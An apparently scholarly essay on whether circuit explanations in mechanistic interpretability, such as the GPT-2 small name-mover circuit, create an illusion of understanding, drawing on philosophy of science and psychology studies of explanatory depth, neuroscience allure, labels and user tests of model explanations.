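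Researchers usually know the behaviour before they start looking for the circuit. Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" when they set out to explain why. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes prediction from accommodation, which is fitting an explanation to evidence one already has. She argues that successful predictions support an explanation more than accommodation does, because they check the imagination of the people who devised it. For her, a claim is a prediction when the person making it doesn't know the answer, even if the event is in the past.

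By this standard, most of the evidence in a circuit paper is accommodation, because researchers give each head a job after seeing what it does. The extra sentence about Mary is an exception. The other evidence still has some value, but a reader who finds every part of the explanation equally convincing is probably giving too much credit to the parts that researchers wrote afterwards.

Hindsight can also affect how people see the experiments. A reader who learns about the backup heads may feel that any sensible person would have expected them, although they surprised the team. A reader who forgets that surprise loses a useful warning about how often plausible stories lead to wrong predictions.

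A circuit explanation picks out a few of a network's many parts and connects them in sequence, so many other explanations were available. Grimm's two sources of error both apply. Researchers familiar with induction heads will readily take seriously an explanation that gives one a role, and may never consider roles that have no name. And a head that attends to "Mary" in sentences about gifts and shops may attend to names in all kinds of sentences. Nobody will notice this without testing those other kinds, the equivalent of Lisa's missing comparison group.

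The preference for a causal story can mislead. Douglas borrows an example from Lipton about air force pilots, who seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. The praise and criticism need not have caused the changes, because a very good or very bad flight is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever anyone says to the pilot. Someone who patches every head on a few dozen prompts and keeps the ones with the largest effects faces a similar problem. Some of those effects will be large partly by luck, so a story that accounts for all of them explains some noise. Measuring the effects again on new prompts is an easy way to check.

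### Reasons to expect better

Quick checks of this kind are the best argument against applying Trout's argument to circuits. His examples mostly come from people who could not experiment on what they were explaining. Ptolemy couldn't move the earth to see whether heavy objects would still fall towards it. An interpretability researcher can remove an attention head, put it back, and try again on a different sentence within minutes. These experiments could supply the intensive feedback that Trout admits can cure overconfidence.

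Experiments also settle questions that observation can't. Grimm gives the example of a barometer, whose reading goes along with storms because both depend on atmospheric pressure. Pushing the needle down by hand will not cause a storm. Similarly, an attention head's weights may go along with the right answer without contributing to it, and a researcher who only looks at the weights can't tell whether they contribute. Ablation and patching test this by changing the model's internal activity directly. Steyvers's subjects improved when they could intervene, and circuit researchers can do so on a scale that few biologists could match.

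Three things weaken this defence.

The first is that the alien problem was tiny. Three aliens form three pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, which gives 27 possible maps, or 25 without the two that form a loop. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million subsets, so nobody can ablate every one. The team found the sets that made the circuit fail only because it searched for them.

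Interventions on networks can also change more than the researcher intends. In Grimm's causal maps, an arrow shows what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the other relationships as they were. The backup heads broke that condition, so the small drop in the score understated how much the Name Movers mattered.

Weather forecasters become well calibrated because they announce a probability and then find out whether it rained. A researcher who runs an ablation and adjusts the explanation to fit learns something about the network but little about how often their own expectations are right, so they could run hundreds of experiments and stay as overconfident as before. To get feedback on their confidence, they have to write down what they expect, and how sure they are, before looking at the result. Doing this a few hundred times would give them roughly the training that Trout thought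 scientists never get.

Readers are in a worse position than researchers because they see only the finished explanation and a selection of the results, and most will never run an ablation. Trout's argument therefore applies to them with fewer qualifications, whatever feedback the researchers had.

### The case for mechanistic explanation

Defenders of circuit research can accept most of this. Trout's own standard for an explanation is accuracy about causes, and circuit researchers at least aim to meet it. Wang and colleagues offered measurements as evidence, not their own satisfaction, and they published the test that their circuit failed.

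The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook also make a positive case for this kind of explanation in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applies an idea much like Salmon's to AI. They argue that methods which explain an AI system piece by piece don't show how the whole system works, which people need to know for purposes such as safety. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together. Biologists never relied on one type of evidence, and their diagrams of cells and nervous systems, though often wrong at first, have become more accurate over time.

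This is a good argument for looking for mechanisms, but it gives much less support to any particular proposed mechanism, and Trout's worry is about particular proposals.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi address that problem more directly in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They list the virtues of a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability, drawing on four schools of thought in the philosophy of science. They recommend that researchers define simplicity more clearly and look for explanations that unify. They also favour compact proofs, in which a researcher uses an account of the mechanism to prove a guarantee about the model's performance. A wrong account will generally not yield a short proof of a strong guarantee, however pleasing it is to read. Trout's argument implies the need for this sort of check, although simplicity and unity need more scrutiny.

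### Simplicity and unity

People find simple, unified explanations satisfying. Downes (2017), responding to Trout's book, quotes Trout's view that with mental processing "easier is better liked", which strengthens the sense of understanding. The feeling may therefore track something real if simplicity is a sign of truth, but otherwise much of the appeal of circuit explanations is irrelevant to whether they are right.

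Simplicity can be evidence for an explanation when it forces people to commit to specific predictions. Imagine a simple explanation that predicts the results of ten ablations and, if true, gives each prediction a 90% chance of being correct. A more flexible explanation is compatible with any result, so it gives each prediction a 50% chance. If nine of the ten predictions are correct, the probability of getting exactly those results is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, under the simple explanation and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the flexible one. The evidence then favours the simple explanation by a factor of about 40. If only five are correct, the evidence favours the flexible explanation by a factor of about 165. The simple explanation gains support because its predictions could have failed, so it gains none if someone wrote it after seeing the ten results.

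A story can also be simple because its author left things out, as with the one about Mary and John. Omissions make a story easier to take in without making it riskier. They are fine in a summary, but the resulting neatness shouldn't count in the story's favour.

Whether networks themselves are simple is a separate question. Méloux and colleagues point out that the field assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. They cite research in which removing many of a network's connections showed that only a fraction were critical to its performance. That is a reason to look for small circuits, but the first one found may not be the one the network uses, since a network with more parts than it needs may contain several that can do the job.

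According to a review of his book *Understanding scientific understanding*, De Regt holds that virtues such as simplicity, scope and familiarity matter only in some contexts, but that every scientific explanation must to some degree be consistent and fit the evidence.

Unity has stronger support in the philosophy of science. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we must accept as basic, and Philip Kitcher later argued that it does so by reusing the same patterns of argument. Newton's mechanics, which covers both falling projectiles and the orbits of the planets, is the usual example. But Douglas notes that some unifications explain hardly anything. Someone who wants to know why a particular metal expands when heated learns little from hearing that all metals do. Other philosophers think that insisting on one unified account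 hinders scientists, because different questions need different explanations.

Circuit research unifies its findings largely through named motifs. If induction heads exist in many networks and do the same thing in each, then one explanation covers many behaviours, which would be a gain. The agreement across networks would also be good evidence for the explanation, as the agreement between different estimates was for Perrin. But Perrin's agreement was good evidence because his estimates could have disagreed. When a researcher finds a head that continues repeated sequences, calls it an induction head, and assumes that it does its usual job in a new task, the agreement comes from the name. That name would have been misleading for the induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

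## Psychology experiments on explanations, labels and pictures

Circuit explanations combine a story about a mechanism with technical detail, named parts and diagrams. Psychologists have tested whether each of these makes people more satisfied with an explanation even when it adds nothing. Most participants were students or members of the public who read short texts about everyday devices or findings in psychology, so the results apply more directly to newcomers reading about a circuit than to the researchers who found it.

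### Stories about mechanisms

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate how well they can explain the way things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a 2024 paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and finally read an expert's explanation.

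In the version Ylikoski describes, participants re-rated their original understanding after each of these tasks. The ratings dropped substantially, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew.

People were much better at judging how well they knew facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) and narratives (such as film plots), and those ratings were fairly accurate. So the illusion isn't just general overconfidence, and because it concerns explanations, it supports Trout's worry better than his own evidence did. Ylikoski adds that other psychologists have criticised the research on general overconfidence on theoretical and methodological grounds. Those criticisms don't apply to Rozenblit and Keil, who used the same procedure to compare mechanisms with other kinds of knowledge.

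A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding does not show how much they actually knew. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports three preregistered studies (with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance) in which ratings fell after people wrote an explanation, even for topics unrelated to the one they had explained. Trying to explain a zipper apparently makes people doubt their understanding in general. The drop is therefore good evidence that people start out too confident, but a poor measure of how overconfident they are about any one topic.

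Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons for the illusion, and all of them could affect someone reading about a circuit:

- People confuse what they remember with what they can work out while looking at the object. A reader with the wiring diagram in view may not notice how much of the explanation is on the page and not in their head.
- People who grasp what a part does feel that they also grasp how it does it. Someone who knows that Name Mover Heads copy a name may feel that they know how a head copies one.
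- An explanation has no obvious end point, so it is hard to test whether one has a complete one.
- People seldom have to give explanations, so they have little experience of failing to.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) also discusses the confusion between what something does and how it does it. People who ask "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually want to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. They may judge their understanding by whether they know how to connect it, then report that as their understanding of the radio. Readers of circuit explanations can easily make the same substitution because most of the vocabulary in those explanations describes functions.

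### Explaining a claim and believing it

Explaining a policy can expose gaps in people's understanding without making their political positions less extreme. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate about a policy after having to explain how it works. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio failed to reproduce this effect in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), which reports three preregistered replications with 1,054 people in total. Their participants reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions were as extreme as before.

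Ylikoski describes an "explanation effect", in which people think an event is much more probable once they have an explanatory story about it. To explain why a claim is true, people have to treat it as true for a while, and afterwards they are more confident in it. So a researcher who writes up a circuit might become less sure that they understand every step but more sure that the circuit is right.

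Explaining something can still help the person who explains it. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, a 2016 review by Lombrozo, describes a study of 13- and 14-year-olds who read a text about the circulatory system. Those who explained it to themselves as they read did better on a later test than those who read it twice, even though many of their explanations were wrong. Researchers suspect that stating a mistaken assumption makes it easier to notice and correct. The benefit came from explaining the text, so reading someone else's explanation may not provide it.

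### The preference for simple stories

Lombrozo also reviews experiments on how much people care about simplicity. In one set, participants chose the most satisfying explanation for a patient's symptoms, knowing how common each disease was. Either one disease explained all the symptoms, or two separate diseases explained them together. Most people preferred the single disease until the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely. If the two-disease explanation were only five times as likely and there were no other possibilities, the single disease would have a one-in-six chance of being right, but most people would still find it more satisfying.

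People who chose a simple explanation when it was unlikely also tended to remember the disease in that explanation as more common than it had been. This tendency was stronger when they chose the explanation before recalling the data, so the choice may have distorted their memory of the evidence.

When the experimenters stated the probability of each explanation, participants chose the more likely one, even if it involved two causes. In a version with clearer numbers, designed for children, adults showed no preference for simplicity. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probability when they can't easily judge probability. This is usually the case with circuits, because nobody knows how common different mechanisms are in language models.

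Other experiments seem to contradict these. Deena Weisberg, Emily Hopkins and Jordan Taylor, in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018), cite findings that people prefer longer explanations and ones with more causes. Part of the reason may be that people count only the causes that are left unexplained. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which a patient's weight loss and fatigue could come from poor appetite and insomnia, or from depression that caused both. The depression explanation has three causes instead of two, but only one of them is left unexplained. People chose it more often than its probability warranted. They apparently like explanations in which everything follows from one starting point, however many steps there are.

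The story about Mary and John has this shape. The repetition of "John" triggers everything else, and adding more heads to the chain does not make it less appealing. MLPs and Negative Name Movers are harder to include because they do not follow from the repetition.

### Irrelevant technical detail

The best-known research on technical detail began with a 2008 experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. They gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Half of the explanations also included information about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument.

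One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. The neuroscience versions opened with a remark that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

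The 81 novices preferred good explanations to bad ones, but they rated bad explanations more highly when these mentioned the brain. So did 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course, but the 48 neuroscience experts did not.

Researchers have repeated the experiment many times since. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a small to moderate effect that varied a lot between experiments. The effect was larger when the same people saw explanations with and without neuroscience. It was also larger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave mock jury verdicts or judged how convincing a text was. Adding neuroscience did not change how much people actually understood.

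That pattern fits Trout's description well, since irrelevant detail increased people's feeling of understanding without improving their understanding. But people were harder to sway when they had to make a decision, such as a verdict, than when they reported how they felt. A reader who finds a circuit paper very satisfying may still not rely on it much when making a decision.

Some of the effect might come from length, since explanations with extra detail are longer. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction, and that the neuroscience did so even without jargon.

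A recent replication shows how much the results depend on the examples. Over 14 years, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, gave 887 German biology and biochemistry students the curse-of-knowledge example. Each student rated one version from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, so the neuroscience made a good explanation less satisfying. The restatement scored about zero either way. This pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, far more than Weisberg and colleagues tested in 2008.

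Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study in which 430 people rated explanations of all 18 original findings. People with less expertise did rate explanations higher when they included neuroscience. But ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good explanations and restatements. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20, a surprisingly small difference given that the restatements explained nothing.

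Circuit explanations can also restate a finding in terms of parts. If someone asks why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" and hears that the Name Mover Heads move the name to the output, they learn where the copying happens but not why the model outputs Mary rather than John, although the answer may feel complete. The details in circuit explanations are usually relevant, however, so the experiments apply more to summaries padded with technical terms than to a paper that tests each part.

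### Detail from other sciences

In 2016 Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor extended the idea from neuroscience to other fields. They found that people prefer explanations that include information from a more fundamental science, even when it is irrelevant, according to Ammerman's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, an article from the researchers' university. People might prefer a biology explanation that mentions some chemistry, for example. This would be the most useful result for circuits, since describing a chatbot's behaviour in terms of attention heads also moves the explanation to a lower level.

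FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, which failed. The effect of the lower-level detail was not significant (p = .376), but neither was the difference between good and bad explanations (p = .062). Because the replication did not clearly detect the difference between an explanation and a restatement, it is a weak test of the subtler effect of lower-level detail.

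*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Its three preregistered experiments used similar and sometimes identical materials to the original study and found no effect. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. Neuroscience has impressed some readers, but other lower-level descriptions may not.

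### Names

In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means the power to make people sleepy. Claire Giffin, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Tania Lombrozo (2017) tested whether people find such explanations satisfying by giving participants explanations of a person's behaviour that referred to a tendency or condition, either with a name for it or without. People found the explanations with a name more satisfying, even though the explanations were otherwise equivalent. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists this result as a case where satisfaction is detached from accuracy.

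A further experiment suggested that this happens because people infer that the members of a named category share some underlying cause, which produces the behaviour. The inference is often sensible. Doctors usually have a reason for naming a disease, so hearing that someone's cough is a symptom of tuberculosis is informative even to a person who knows nothing else about tuberculosis. But people draw the same inference when nobody has found a cause.

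Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman (2018) found that people were more satisfied with an explanation that used a label when they learned that other people commonly used the label, even though this gave them no more information about what they were trying to explain. Wide use of a label suggests that someone knows what it refers to.

Readers may also draw this inference from named motifs. Someone who sees the name "induction head" will probably infer that researchers understand the head's internal mechanism and that this mechanism produces the behaviour in question. But the name is the same whether a researcher has tested the head thoroughly, tested it a little, or only noticed that its attention pattern looks familiar.

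Other laboratories have tested label effects much less than the neuroscience effect, and the label experiments used unfamiliar names for people's behaviour, not names for parts of a machine. The explanation for the label effect is plausible, but it is unclear how large the effect is for technical terms in a specialist's own field.

### Brain images and graphs

The evidence that pictures make explanations more convincing is weaker. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the scientific reasoning in an article more highly when it came with a brain image than when it came with another kind of image or none. Many people took this to mean that brain images are especially persuasive.

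Michael and four colleagues (2013) replicated McCabe and Castel's experiment several times and combined the results with the original data, for a total of nearly 2,000 people. They estimated that a brain image beside an article has a tiny effect on how much people agree with its conclusions, and the plausible range included zero. Other researchers who tried similar experiments at about the same time also found no effect.

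Text about the brain influenced people more than pictures of it did. Michael and colleagues mention a study in which mock jurors given written evidence from brain scans returned more guilty verdicts, and another in which meaningless mathematics raised people's ratings of scientific abstracts. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins concluded that images are not the source of the neuroscience effect, because several teams had obtained it with text alone. Bennett and McLaughlin also found in their analysis that text had a larger effect than images.

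In 2016 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a drug worked if its description included a simple graph, even though the graph only repeated information in the text. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018) ran four replications with a total of 623 people and found that the graph made the description no more persuasive, and sometimes less so. It did seem to improve people's understanding very slightly. Another reason to discount the original result is that Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

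These failures don't show that the pictures in circuit papers are harmless. A reader can follow a news article without the brain image next to it, but a wiring diagram contains much of the explanation. A reader who sees an arrow between two heads will believe that one head affects the other, and studies of decorative pictures can't show how critically people read such an arrow. The animated reconstruction of a road accident that more than doubled hindsight bias may be a better comparison, because it also showed people how one thing led to another. Studies in which people see a network's internals are an even closer test.

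The experiments give more reason to worry about the words that accompany circuit diagrams than about the diagrams themselves. Attractive graphics are probably not to blame for making the explanations feel certain.

### Readers who are experts

Among lay readers, the illusion of explanatory depth has held up well, and irrelevant neuroscience has a small but real effect on how they judge explanations. The effects of brain images, simple graphs and lower-level detail from other sciences have mostly failed to replicate. Experts judge explanations differently from lay readers, but not always better.

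Experts are less susceptible to irrelevant detail from their own field. The 48 experts in the 2008 study found good explanations less satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Participants in the online study by Väth and colleagues ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The researchers estimated that irrelevant neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for the least expert group. For comparison, giving a real explanation instead of a restatement doubled the odds. The effect of irrelevant neuroscience shrank with expertise and disappeared somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. Among postdocs, lecturers and professors, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the odds by about 40%. The estimates for the least and most expert groups are approximate because the researchers fitted a straight line through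 six levels of expertise and the least expert group had only 37 people.

But the experts in that study were not significantly better than anyone else at telling good explanations from restatements. Some people with years of academic experience gave restatements a 2 or a 3, the highest ratings available. In a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, which Väth and colleagues summarise, experts did better, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. But the ratings of bad explanations had a standard deviation of 1.97, so quite a few experts must have liked them.

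Experience with a field's vocabulary thus seems to keep people from being impressed by it, but does not reliably help them notice that an explanation is empty. An interpretability researcher probably won't be swayed by an unnecessary mention of attention heads, but might still accept a circuit story that just restates the network's behaviour and attributes it to a part with a suitable name.

Experts also have the illusion of explanatory depth. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016) found that people with more education judged their ability to explain familiar topics fairly accurately, but overrated their ability to explain topics in their college subject. They had forgotten much of the detail without realising it. Fisher and Keil call this the "curse of expertise".

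### Whether scientists are prone to the illusion

No experiment in this literature has asked scientists to rate their understanding of their own theories and then explain those theories in full. The claim that scientists overrate their understanding relies on other arguments, and Ylikoski makes the most detailed one. Scientists have the same kind of minds as everyone else, and their training covers how to collect and present data but hardly ever how to judge an explanation. Journals have strict rules about reporting methods, but explanations usually go in the discussion section, where editors tolerate vagueness.

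He also thinks scientists are in a harder position than Rozenblit and Keil's participants, who could compare their accounts of a zipper with an expert's. A scientist working on an unsolved problem has nothing to compare an explanation with. The specialists whom scientists trust about other fields also have reasons to exaggerate how much they understand.

Ylikoski lists several ways this could go wrong, and two of them fit circuit research well. People confuse how well an explanation would account for the facts if it were true with how much evidence supports it. Scientists who work with a complicated representation may also confuse understanding the representation with understanding what it represents. Learning to read a circuit diagram takes effort, and succeeding feels like an achievement. But someone can understand the diagram completely and still be wrong about GPT-2 small, just as a historian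 can understand an abandoned theory of the planets.

He rightly calls his suggestions speculative and says that researchers could test them. They show that scientists could easily be subject to the illusion, but not how often or how badly. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, is more hopeful. He accepts that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose understanding of mechanisms is coarse and full of gaps, but he points out that science works anyway. If he is right, a scientist's overconfidence may do less damage than that of someone working alone.

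Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. His calculation supported that answer but not the reason he gave for it, which was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

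Shiffrin and colleagues think accurate models make the problem worse, because people who can predict a result tend to assume they know its cause and stop looking for a better account. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and they admit it is hard to tell whether scientists know when their understanding is an illusion. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that scientists in general suffer from such illusions. He argues that those who treat every explanation as provisional and try to prove it wrong will know how much they don't understand.

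Forgetting over time may matter as much as attitude. Shiffrin and colleagues note that a scientist who understood a study well when submitting it may remember little more than its conclusion months or years later. For GPT-2 small, the scientist would remember the three steps about Mary and John but forget that the circuit failed the completeness test.

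## Experiments with people shown explanations of a model

Researchers have also shown people explanations of AI models, a few of them based on a model's internal activity. Some of these studies measure whether people feel they understand or trust the model, usually by asking them, while others test what people can do with the explanation, usually by having them predict the model's behaviour. Testing Trout's argument requires both measures from the same people, because he worries that the feeling of understanding can grow without any gain in accuracy.

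Researchers still run studies that measure only how people feel about explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured people's perceived understanding and trust when a language model explained charts that were themselves meant to explain another model. The paper suggests that this extra help may be most valuable to people with little experience of such charts. That is plausible, but a fluent explanation could increase inexperienced readers' perceived understanding and trust whether or not it was correct.

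### Predicting what a unit responds to

The most careful tests of ability concern feature visualisations. An algorithm makes these images by starting with random noise and changing the pixels step by step so that a chosen unit in an image network responds more strongly. Extra constraints keep the picture from looking like noise. The result might resemble a dog's face or a striped texture, and viewers can easily feel that they know what the unit detects.

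Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict a unit's responses. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants did little better than guessing without reference images. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit. The team had included the ordinary photographs only as a baseline.

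Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Among their correct answers, they were highly confident much more often with the photographs, which had helped them more, than with the synthetic images. They disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and the average rating was neutral. Their confidence may have matched how much the images helped because they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Trout thinks that scientists rarely get feedback like that.

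The test was deliberately easy, since one photograph came from the images that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can predict the effect of an intervention, which is closer to circuit research. Advocates claim that feature visualisations isolate what causes a unit to respond, whereas a photograph of a dog leaves unclear whether the unit is responding to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more.

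The team recruited 323 crowd workers and gave each one a single type of reference image or none. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object matters. Reference images helped a little. People who saw feature visualisations were right 67% of the time, but people who saw photographs or other alternatives did about equally well, so the synthetic images had no special advantage in showing causes. The paper's two first authors also took the test, and no type of image clearly helped them more than the others.

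In the largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. Units did not tend to be easier to understand in larger models or models trained on more data, though the researchers had thought they might be. Units in two of the most modern designs were somewhat harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, a much older network. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all the models.

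That 80% accuracy fell when the team made the task slightly harder for two of the models. Instead of the photographs with the most extreme activations, they used ones from the 99th percentile, so about 1% of images activated the unit more strongly. The drop was large with photographs as references, and accuracy was close to chance with synthetic images. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one. The team also checked whether the harder photographs might belong to a separate behaviour of the unit, but activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak.

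This matters because researchers commonly decide what a unit detects by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Someone might see nine images of dogs' faces, correctly predict the unit's response to another extreme image, and conclude that they understand the unit. They would have good evidence about its strongest responses but almost none about the rest. However, the experiments tested single units, and a circuit researcher would normally add ablations and other evidence before deciding what a unit does.

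*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible explanation for the weakness of synthetic images. Images made for the last layer of one widely studied network take very different paths through most of the network than natural photographs do. The paper also manipulates networks so that the images become misleading, which is a more severe problem than giving little help. Tests of prediction have also become part of developing new methods. For example, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a task with covered photographs to test a newer kind of synthetic image on 191 people.

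### Explanations of single predictions

Other experiments study tools that explain a model's output by showing how much each input contributed to it. These tools do not describe mechanisms inside the model, but they have many more users than circuit explanations do, and some of the experiments tested professionals.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a standard explanation tool. They built six common problems into the task. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as someone might do to fill in missing values. The model therefore learned that being exactly 38 is a strong sign of a high income, and the tool's chart showed a spike at that age.

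Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the team counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only four noticed the problem with age. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because the tools were public and popular. Similarly, people are more satisfied by a label when they learn that others use it.

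These two numbers do not give a calibration score, because the confidence ratings were about the charts, while the problems were in the data. A person could read a chart perfectly and still miss problems in the data behind it. But the team also surveyed 197 data scientists, and few could accurately describe what the charts displayed.

About half of the survey participants saw manipulated explanations that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants were no less confident than the others that they understood the charts or that the explanations were reasonable. They had less confidence in the model, but the manipulation did not significantly reduce their willingness to use it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness to deploy above neutral, though more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve it.

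Confidence was also somewhat informative in this survey. Participants who used one of the two tools read its charts more accurately than those who used the other, and they were more confident that they understood the charts. People could apparently tell a clear chart from a confusing one, but they were poor at noticing when a clear chart was false.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested more directly whether the illusion of explanatory depth applies to explanations of AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), they asked people without technical training to imagine lending money online. An AI system predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as the borrower's education and credit history, and coloured shading showed how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. The participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale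 at several stages. The results for the 107 people who took part online were:

| Stage | Average self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

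Participants got 2.66 of the eight predictions right on average, when guessing would have given about 1.9, so they had learned a little. The explanations raised their ratings, which didn't change noticeably when they explained the model or took the test. Their ratings fell only when they saw their results, after which 72 of the 107 lowered theirs.

Chromik and colleagues also ran the study with 40 people supervised by a moderator. Writing an explanation lowered this group's average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. They spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 minutes for the people online, so a serious attempt to explain may expose gaps that a quick attempt misses. This suggests that asking readers whether they could explain a circuit is a weaker check than having them predict the results of experiments and then showing them the answers.

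Everyone in the study saw the plain predictions first and the explanations second, and nobody took the test before seeing the explanations. The explanations might therefore have improved people's predictions as much as their ratings, or not at all. The rise in ratings from 4.33 to 4.75 might even come from spending more time with the model.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) compared people who saw explanations of a model with people who did not. All participants could edit pieces of text and see how the model's prediction changed. Afterwards, they were only slightly better than chance at predicting the model's output on new texts, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy. This was true even for a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and which researchers usually consider easy to understand. Circuit researchers are better placed than Ptolemy because they can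 experiment, but experimenting does not guarantee that they will learn how a model behaves.

People can also draw wrong conclusions from an accurate explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), 200 people interpreted four kinds of explanation, all of them faithful to the model. Some inferred things that the explanations did not specify, and these people were more confident than those who avoided the mistake. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a circuit explanation. The three-step story about GPT-2 small does not cover what the Name Movers do in sentences without gifts, but a reader may assume that they always copy the remaining name.

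### Trait scores read from a chatbot's activations

Only a few studies have shown ordinary users information from inside a language model. In one, *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design an emotional support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a chatbot's personality. Half then saw a colourful circular "sunburst" chart predicting the chatbot's traits, such as empathy, honesty and toxicity. The other half saw only definitions of the traits.

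The predictions came from the activations of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, such as empathy, the team collected the model's responses under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the activations for each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a vector b that points in the direction of the trait. To score a new system prompt, they took the activations a at the prompt's last token and calculated

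s = (a · b) / ‖b‖,

which measures how far a extends in the direction of b. They then rescaled the scores to make traits comparable. This method locates a direction associated with a trait but doesn't identify the parts that produce the behaviour, so the chart is not a circuit explanation. It does share the appeal of one, because it seems to let people see inside the model.

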